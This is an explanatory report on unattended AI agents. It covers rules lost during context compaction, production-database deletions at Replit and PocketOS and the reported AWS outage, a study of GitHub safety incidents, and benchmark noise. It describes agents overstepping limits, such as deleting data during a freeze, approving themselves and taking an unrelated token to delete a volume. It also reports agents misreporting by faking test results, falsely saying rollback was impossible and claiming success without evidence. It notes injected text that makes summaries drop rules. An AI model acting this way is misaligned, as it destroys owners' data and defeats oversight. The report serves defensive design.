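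Compaction increased violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow these general norms without any instruction. An owner's request to wait for approval belongs with the organisation-specific rules, because deleting old newsletters is otherwise normal for an agent.

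Chen deliberately forced very short summaries, so the 30% is not an estimate for everyday use. In a separate test, agents broke the rules in 7% of episodes when summaries were limited to 300 words and in 28% when they were limited to 15. But repeated compaction raised the violation rate to 78% after four rounds, and an always-on agent is likely to go through more than four.

An outsider can also cause the loss deliberately. Chen planted text in a document telling the summariser to leave out old compliance notes. With the most effective of several wordings for each model, the violation rate for the organisation-specific rules reached 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% for GLM-5.1 and 100% for DeepSeek. An agent that reads email is exposed to this because other people wrote most of the text in its inbox.

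### Why benchmark scores don't reveal the loss

Salle and colleagues studied longer, more realistic tasks. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch and may not copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. These three rules appear only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the summary prompt contained an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

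This barely showed in the scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that was only in the conversation. The researchers didn't show that lost rules led to cheating, since in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

They also checked 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, which contained 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

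| Kind of constraint | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

In Wang and colleagues' main tests, by contrast, the summaries kept only 17% of rules on average. Those tests mostly used open models and placed one rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated conversation. Salle and colleagues counted feature requests as constraints, which an agent needs to continue its work. For a rule like Yue's, the 36.8% figure is probably the most relevant, since it comes from real use and covers things the agent was told not to do. Even at that rate, an owner learns very little from seeing the rule survive one compaction.

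### Keeping the rule outside the conversation

Rewording an instruction helps somewhat. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, summaries kept 36% of rules from the first message and 80% of those from the most recent one. Calling a rule important also helped, as did repeating it, though the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repeats. An owner who isn't watching can't time a reminder for just before compaction, so the harness has to preserve the rule.

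A simple way to preserve a rule is to keep it in a file and reload it after every compaction. Claude Code does this with a project's main instruction file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* recommends OpenClaw's memory file for the same reason, and Yue's agent saved the approval rule there after the incident. But the harness has to reload the file. When Chen put a rule in a memory entry inside the history, compaction raised violations by 45 points, almost as much as the 50 points for a rule in an ordinary user message. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left out of compaction.

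Chen also tried pinning, in which the harness stores rules separately and adds them back word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. Agents with pinned rules still carried out 99% of permitted actions, so they weren't refusing everything. Wang and colleagues collected rules automatically by having a small model read each user message and record any lasting instruction. Their list kept 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the dataset.

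Pinning works only for rules that someone can state in a sentence, and pinned rules can still be broken. Chen found that a fake operator message cancelling them led to violations in 17% of episodes, and that labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered this only to 10%. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a related system and found small gains over cutting off old text, but much of the gain disappeared when the system was compared with a better compaction method. The benefit of pinning therefore depends on how badly the existing harness handles rules.

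The model may also disregard a rule that is in its context. Wang and colleagues repeated their inbox experiment with the instruction restated in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Prohibitions can also weaken without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that, across 4,416 trials, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with instructions to do something held steady.

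### Enforcing approval in code

Wang and colleagues' delete tool ran as soon as the agent called it. If the tool had required real approval from the user, none of those deletions would have happened, whatever the summary contained. Claude Code has rules like this, which its own program checks when the model attempts a tool call. Compaction can't remove them because they don't depend on the conversation.

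Such a check has to cover every route to the action. Yue's agent deleted mail by running shell commands, so an approval step on a "delete email" tool would not have stopped it. Restricting the agent's credential is more reliable. The agent could have read-only access to the mail and write the deletions it suggests to a list. A separate program with its own credential would delete the listed messages after the owner approved them.

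This works less well for agents that run without anyone present, because an approval step can leave a scheduled job waiting all night. Many instructions are also hard to turn into code. A program can easily block purchases over $100, but it can't easily check whether an agent has "kept the changes small". Salle and colleagues found that summaries often lose instructions about how to work. Those instructions are often this vague, so a reloaded file or a pinned rule may be the best option for them.

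An owner also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". The messages in Yue's screenshot all contained other words, which may be why none of them worked. It is worth testing the stop command from a phone while the agent runs a harmless loop, and setting up remote access to the supervisor in case the command fails.

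Testing with a lowered token limit, so that a small inbox triggers compaction, saves time and money but can overstate how well rules survive, because shorter histories are easier to summarise. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the rules, and the share fell steadily as the histories grew. A better test gives the agent a copy of the full inbox, lets it compact several times at the normal limit, and records any attempt to delete a message before the owner has approved it.

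## Agents with production credentials: deleted databases and a cloud outage

An agent moved from a terminal to a daemon can lose permissions it needs, but an agent with too many permissions can do more damage. Between July 2025 and April 2026, two coding agents deleted live databases, and a third reportedly took down part of a cloud service. All three had credentials, such as passwords or API tokens, for production, the live system that customers use. Developers normally test changes in a separate development or staging environment first.

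As far as anyone has reported, none of the three agents ran as a daemon. But a scheduled agent running under a developer's account can read the same files and tokens, and use them with nobody watching.

### Replit: one database for development and production

Replit is a platform where people build and host apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion affected records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the failure and called it "unacceptable", according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture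 following live database deletion*.

The agent had access to the production database without having to look for a credential. It needed a database to build the app, and Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit originally used a single database for both development and production. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent. SaaStr complained that Replit had no planning-only mode, so users couldn't discuss ideas without risking changes to live code. Nobody has established whether the instruction was still in the agent's context when it deleted the data.

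The agent incorrectly claimed that rollback was impossible and made up test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. Replit recovered the deleted data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent made the false claim because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on the data or overwritten it.

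Within 72 hours Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. Replit also made the agent better at looking things up in the documentation and planned a chat-only mode, according to its post *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. Development and production databases now run on different infrastructure. Changes can still reach production when a user publishes an update, and Replit warns in its documentation that some changes need careful planning to avoid data loss.

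### PocketOS: a staging task with a production token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, which the cloud company Railway hosted. PocketOS's founder gives a detailed account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway confirms the main events (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

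The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage). It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the production volume, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

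Staging and production were separate environments, but the token worked in both. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including one limited to a single project and environment, but that this token had the broadest scope because Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Each is partly right. With a token limited to staging, the agent couldn't have deleted the production volume. But Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably production ones, and Abdelwahab doesn't list a simple token for domain operations alone. A token limited to the production environment would probably still have allowed the deletion.

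When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, like the apology from Yue's email agent, is weak evidence of the agent's earlier reasoning. The agent also admitted breaking a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. As quoted, that rule covers only git, a tool for tracking changes to code, not a cloud company's API. Crane argues that written rules are only advice to a model and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits. That argument holds whether the agent ignored the rule or the rule didn't apply.

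A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which agents mostly use, deleted it immediately. A reply in the Railway support forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* says the dashboard's grace period had existed for some time. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

The volume's backups also seemed to be gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as people arrived to collect their cars. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

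On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the API call had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS could not have known this during the outage.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data.

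### AWS: two accounts of one interruption

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their AWS spending. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, linked the interruption to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro.

The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, TechRadar's summary of the newspaper's report. One source said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to the report as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

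Amazon blames user error, namely a misconfigured role (a set of AWS permissions that a person or program can take on). It argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also says that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, that storage and databases kept working, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. According to CRN, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro requests authorisation.

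Amazon confirms the month, the service and the permissions fault. In its statement, it doesn't mention the reported deletion or give a duration, so those details depend on the Financial Times's sources. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false". Outsiders can't settle that dispute without Amazon's internal review.

How Kiro got the role is also unclear, but it may simply have used the engineers' own access. A secondary article listed by AI Incident Database claims that the engineers had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro's changes didn't trigger a second engineer's approval, which a person's changes would typically need. Amazon's fixes partly support this, since they include mandatory peer review for production access. Neither side mentions lost data or says whether the engineers could have tried the change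 in a test environment first.

### Would a person or a script have done the same?

Amazon's argument applies to all three cases. If these were ordinary access-control mistakes, the agent's involvement hardly matters. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, similarly argues that such deletions are failures of tools, not agents. Madden has a commercial interest in that view, writing on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools. The argument is still strong, because separate databases or narrower permissions would have prevented the Replit and PocketOS deletions whatever the agents decided to do.

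People also delete the wrong thing. Abdelwahab writes that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, but the GitLab engineer surely knew this and still deleted the wrong thing on the primary database server.

Still, having the same credentials doesn't mean doing the same thing with them. The first two columns here are judgements about likely behaviour:

| | A script | A person | The agent |
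|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Makes only the changes in its code | Probably stops when told about the freeze | Deleted the database |
| PocketOS | Exits with an error at the credential mismatch | Probably corrects the staging credential or asks a colleague | Found another token and deleted a volume |
| AWS | Rebuilds the environment if someone wrote it to do so | Might rebuild it, perhaps after a colleague's review | Reportedly chose to delete and rebuild it |

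Amazon's argument is most convincing for its own outage. Deployment scripts often replace whole environments, so a script or an engineer with the wrong role could easily have interrupted Cost Explorer in the same way.

It is weakest for PocketOS. A script that managed domains could have held Crane's token for years without deleting anything, because its author never wrote a call to `volumeDelete`. A person could have caused the same loss by hitting an error in staging, searching unrelated files for a token, and sending a deletion request directly to the API, but that is unlikely. The permissions mistake led to an outage because the agent searched for a credential and decided to delete the volume.

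The nine seconds matter less than the headlines suggest. A person who sent the same request would have lost the volume just as quickly.

Access control limits how much damage an agent can do, and the agent's behaviour affects how likely that damage is. A developer can read a script to see which calls it makes before giving it a token, but an agent may make any call its token allows and use any other token it can find. So a permissions review for an agent has to include every credential in the files, environment variables and login sessions the agent can reach.

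A supervisor can make this easier. systemd can run an agent under its own user account and hide other users' home directories, and a container has only the files and secrets that someone puts into it. An agent set up this way on a separate machine or account wouldn't have found Crane's token. The protection is lost if the scheduled job fails for lack of a key and the developer copies in the broad token from the terminal to fix it.

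Giving staging and production separate credentials works the same way. If an agent has only the staging credentials and mistakes production for staging, its commands are refused. Production changes can then wait for a person's approval, as with the list of suggested email deletions. An agent that repairs production at night can't wait for approval, but it could have a role that lets it restart services without letting it delete storage.

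### How often users report this kind of damage

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub about AI coding tools and models, to find out what else goes wrong during ordinary work. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. Three people, including the first author, then reviewed those and confirmed 547. On two small validation sets, the other two reviewers agreed almost perfectly with the first author (Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00).

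The researchers sorted the incidents into 33 types of risk. One incident could have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100. These are the main categories:

| What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access restriction | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
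| Claimed to have done something it hadn't | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presented unverified work as safe | 50 | 9.1% |
| Exposed secrets or private data | 44 | 8.0% |
| Broke the machine or deployment process | 24 | 4.4% |

The researchers rated 326 incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. One incident closely resembles the one at PocketOS, where the agent also searched for a credential. A user asked Claude Code to debug part of a web service that was returning an authorisation error. Instead of asking for a test token, the agent searched the user's machine, took secrets from `.env.server` and put them in a web request, which exposed them in external logs.

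The researchers also tried to separate faults in the model from faults in the harness, the software around it. They attributed nine of 15 incidents to the model and six to the harness. The 95% Wilson interval for the model's share is about 36% to 80%, so the split is weak evidence about which kind of fault is more common. It does suggest that better permissions and better models would each prevent some of the incidents.

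Like the earlier counts of bugs in coding agents, these figures aren't failure rates, and users are probably more likely to report a deleted database than a small unwanted edit. Bug fixing and set-up tasks accounted for over 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's power to change things. That is plausible, but these may also be the tasks people most often give to agents, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate the risk per task. The incidents they dated end in January 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

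The selection also left out many of the faults that appear under a process supervisor. The researchers dropped six agent frameworks because their issue pages contained mostly interface bugs, local environment errors and similar problems, and they removed set-up errors from the remaining frameworks' issues.

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that functional benchmarks, which check whether an agent completed its task, rarely measure unauthorised changes, hidden data loss or leaked secrets. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix real software bugs and the benchmark runs tests on the repaired code. The tests can pass even if the agent also read a password or deleted an unrelated file. They didn't measure how often that happens in benchmark runs, but their review of 185 research papers found only two that covered any of the three most common categories in the table.

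Some damage also appears too slowly for a test to catch. In another incident, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a development database on Microsoft's Azure cloud for 35 MB of data. The agent chose a $375-a-month database without warning the developer. The database worked, and the developer discovered the cost six months later from a $2,400 bill.

A benchmark container usually has no production database to destroy and no stray token to find, so an agent that behaves like the one at PocketOS could still get a perfect score. A tester could learn more by giving the agent a staging task with a mismatched credential, on a disposable copy of the cloud account, and leaving a second token in an unrelated file. After the run, even if the staging task succeeded, the tester checks whether the agent used that token and whether the copy's "production" volume still exists.

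## Benchmark evidence: resource limits, faulty tasks and live websites

Most benchmark agents run like scheduled agents, in a container with nobody to answer questions. Researchers can give the same agent the same tasks hundreds of times and change one condition between runs, which is hard with a live business. Much of the evidence in this section comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The research group Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a container image and a test script. The agent works in the container, the script checks the result, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually averaged over several repeats.

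### The same agent with more memory

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment that began when the company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Kubernetes and their scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of Pod errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was the way their system enforced resource limits. A container has a guaranteed memory allocation, which the system reserves in advance, and a hard limit, at which the system kills the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifies memory and processor resources for each task, and the engineers had used the specified amount for both settings. If a task specified 2 GB, the system would kill a container that needed 2.1 GB for half a second while installing a package, even if the agent was about to solve the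 task. The leaderboard used a different hosting provider, which let containers briefly exceed the specified amount.

The engineers then tried six configurations, from strict enforcement of the specified resources (1x) to no cap at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. These are the results at 1x, at 3x and without a cap:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
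|---|---|---|
| 1x, with no room above the guarantee | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if resources had no effect. Up to 3x, more headroom prevented crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

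In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects which AI model appears better at statistics.

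Six points is about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and the top agents on a leaderboard are often closer together than that. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless both results came from the same documented configuration. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where fixing bugs takes less memory. Across 227 problems with 10 attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure this.

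### Memory spikes that last a second or two

The way coding agents use memory helps explain the crashes at 1x. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) first ran Claude Code on 144 software tasks in containers with no limits and recorded memory use every second. The harness used a steady 185 MB or so. Almost all other memory use came in bursts of one or two seconds, mostly while the agent was running tests or installing packages. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB.

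If an operator sets the hard memory limit near average use, the agent will be killed during its first large test run and lose everything in its context. Reserving enough for the peak wastes over 90% of the memory. A low guaranteed amount with a high limit avoids both problems if the agents sharing a machine don't all peak at once. Monitoring programs that react to memory pressure are too slow for bursts this short.

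Memory can also build up during a run. In 85% of the tasks with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and sometimes up to 502 MB from earlier attempts stayed in use. An agent that stays within its memory limit on the first attempt might exceed it and be killed on the fifth, so a short trial with an easy task is weak evidence that the limit is high enough.

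Zheng and colleagues propose a separate control group for each tool call, so that the system can slow down a test run that uses too many resources without killing the harness. This is similar to what the Cursor user suggested for stopping leftover processes. The coding agents tested by Li and colleagues had no memory limits of their own, so for now this protection would have to come from outside the agent.

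### Time limits and excluded runs

Time limits have an even larger effect than memory limits. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evaluated 19 model-harness combinations on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. More than half of the failed runs timed out. The share was 68% for Claude Code and 18% for Gemini CLI.

The researchers then gave some of the agents up to 32 times as long. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic harness. With the longer limit, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mostly made the model faster, although the original scores could suggest that it made the model more capable. Speed may still be what the owner needs if a job has to finish before the office opens.

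Some agents that ran out of time had already finished the work. The benchmark tests whatever an agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed. A supervisor that records a failure when it kills a job at the deadline could therefore mark finished work as failed, and restarting the job might repeat that work.

These figures leave out runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, such as sandbox crashes, login errors and interruptions at the model provider. Those runs made up roughly 27% of all runs in that analysis. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring a model's capability, but an unattended agent can also face an expired login or an unavailable provider, and its owner can't exclude those failures. Some scores also omit whole tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure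 problems.

The maintainers have since changed the limits. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, every task has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, according to Terminal-Bench. Eight hours was still sometimes too short for Claude Sonnet 5, which used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers chose the processor and memory limits with Anthropic's method, by running the tasks with a lot of headroom and then selecting a setting that didn't affect the scores. They also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. The remaining errors are mostly model refusals and answers that exceed the output length limit.

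Under the new version numbering, any change to the agent's resources requires a new major version and a complete rerun, as a change to the tasks does. The rule is sensible given the size of the effects, and owners could apply it to their own agents. For example, an agent that passed its tests with 8 GB of memory needs testing again before it moves to a container with 4 GB.

### Tasks that rejected correct answers

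Resource limits are only one reason a capable agent may score badly. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, even though people had reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat on them before release. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. In 12, an external dependency, such as a package or website, had changed since release. Eight had unsuitable resources or other problems with their environment. Some tasks had more than one defect. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes list nine tasks with changed dependencies instead of 12.

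To find the defects, one AI agent gathered evidence about each task, a second classified the problem, and a third checked the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. Maintainers then decided what to change. They ultimately repaired about 57% of the flagged tasks, so the human review was necessary.

The repairs make it possible to compare bad grading with tight resources. Each of these tasks had repairs of only one kind. In the last one, a broken build had allowed wrong answers to pass:

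| Task | What the maintainers repaired | Solved in 2.0 | Solved in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| crack-7z-hash | Time and memory | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| gpt2-codegolf | Memory | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| torch-pipeline-parallelism | Memory | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference answer | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The two largest gains came from accepting correct solutions that the old tests had rejected. Gains were much smaller on the three tasks where only the time or memory limit was raised, though three tasks are too few for a general estimate. Some test repairs didn't raise the score. Still, it makes sense to check the grading before blaming a low benchmark score on the infrastructure.

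Across the whole benchmark, scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by as many as three places, but the overall ranking stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Other benchmarks besides Terminal-Bench also have faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used benchmark, are broken.

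Defects in the environment can also affect one harness more than another. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues report that one of its fixes installed a standard package of process tools, because Claude Code crashed without it. Another limited the number of processor cores visible in a container, because the agent's parallel build had been running out of memory. Such fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A scheduled agent in a minimal container could have either problem.

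Scores can differ between versions of the benchmark for reasons unrelated to running conditions. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% in version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. The score fell mainly because version 3.0 has 74 new and much harder tasks. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's contributors, lists a top score of 71.2% on version 4.1 for Copilot Fusion, followed by 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The models, tasks and limits all changed between 3.0 and 4.1, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them.

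### Ten runs of the same agent

An agent's score can also change when the same setup is run again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses at two settings each. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a single configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

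The experiments also varied temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each token. At zero, the model should choose the most likely token and produce the same answer every time. In practice, rounding in the hardware and the way a provider groups requests still cause small differences. One model's scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

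The largest of these spreads is as big as Anthropic's 6-point difference. With one run at each memory setting, the engineers couldn't have distinguished the effect of memory from luck. Smaller differences take more runs to detect.

An average also hides how consistent an agent is. Two other measures show this better. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, then, writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

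pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For a task solved in 8 of 10 runs, pass@5 is 100%, because any five of those runs include a success, while pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Pass@5 suits a developer who can retry until something works, and pass^5 suits a job that runs unchecked every weeknight.

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt in one harness. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Devstral 2, a stronger model, was more consistent. It averaged 63.5% and solved 49.1% all five times. Current models are stronger still and may vary less. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a margin of 1.8 points, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

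Results may vary more on longer tasks that span several applications. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software, which it resets to an identical state before each run. It reports that the same agent's scores on one task ranged from 0 (complete failure) to 0.679 (most of the work done). An always-on agent also compacts its history into summaries, which the harnesses in the 60,000 runs never did, and each summary could change what the agent does next.

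### How a run goes wrong

Benchmark scores don't show when an agent made its mistake or whether anyone could have noticed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models in three harnesses; 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people independently checked every failed run and settled the final labels. The labels mark the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

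Half of the failed runs contained the decisive error by step 7. Recovery typically became impossible around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. The median failed run continued to step 27.

In one run, the agent was supposed to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to change into the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory, and the first error appeared 21 steps later, when it tried to commit the files. A launchd job that starts at the root of the disk instead of in the project folder can lead to the same mistake, and if the task doesn't end with a commit, there may be no error at all.

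False assumptions like this were the most common cause, at 30.7% of failed runs. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0%, and obstacles in the environment for only 8.8%. The figure for obstacles is probably too low for agents under a supervisor, because the researchers excluded 1,197 of their 5,040 planned runs for ending abnormally, mostly because of the infrastructure or the harness. Some of the false assumptions were also about the environment. One agent saw "sudo: not found", which means that a program is missing, and concluded that it had no permission to create a directory.

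Making mistakes didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of the successful runs also recovered from at least one error. The difference was in how the agents reacted. In successful runs, 92% responded to at least one error message while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Once a failed run could no longer recover, this is how the agent spent most of its remaining steps:

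| What the agent did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% |

The agent fabricated a success in 26% of failed runs, including runs where fabrication wasn't the main activity. A supervisor would probably record such a run as completed.

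The researchers also tested whether another model could warn of failure in time, by giving it only the first part of each run. When it warned that a run was beyond recovery, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of such runs. Knowing the task's requirements helped, because some errors can be seen only by comparing the run with what the user asked for. Because it misses most failing runs, a model is of limited use as a health check, though it would still catch some failures that a port check can't.

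All seven models are from 2025 or earlier in their series, and their pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, far below current scores. These results therefore don't establish how often newer models make the same mistakes. The delay between an error and its first symptom is likely to remain a problem even for better models, since it depends partly on the tools, such as a `cd` command that prints no output.

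### Websites that change or refuse the visitor

Unlike a container image, which stays the same until someone rebuilds it, a website can change at any time, so early benchmarks for web agents used saved copies of pages. *WebCanvas* (2024) adapted tasks from one of these benchmarks, Mind2Web, to live websites and found that models that did well on saved pages didn't necessarily do well online. Results also varied with the location of the agent's IP address. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were impossible or had outdated answers.

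The Online-Mind2Web benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. When it was built, developers were reporting success rates of about 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. Human graders judged that the best of six agents tested on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and that four of the others completed only about 30%.

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both use live websites, but their tasks differ, and this accounts for much of the gap. The researchers wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer in it. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The researchers also told the six agents not to use Google Search, which removed a shortcut.

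Grading also contributed, because WebVoyager's automatic judge often accepted an agent's final message even when it was wrong. The new benchmark's judge uses the agent's actions and screenshots instead, but it still makes mistakes. With GPT-4o, it scored Operator at 71.8% on the same runs that people scored at 61.3%.

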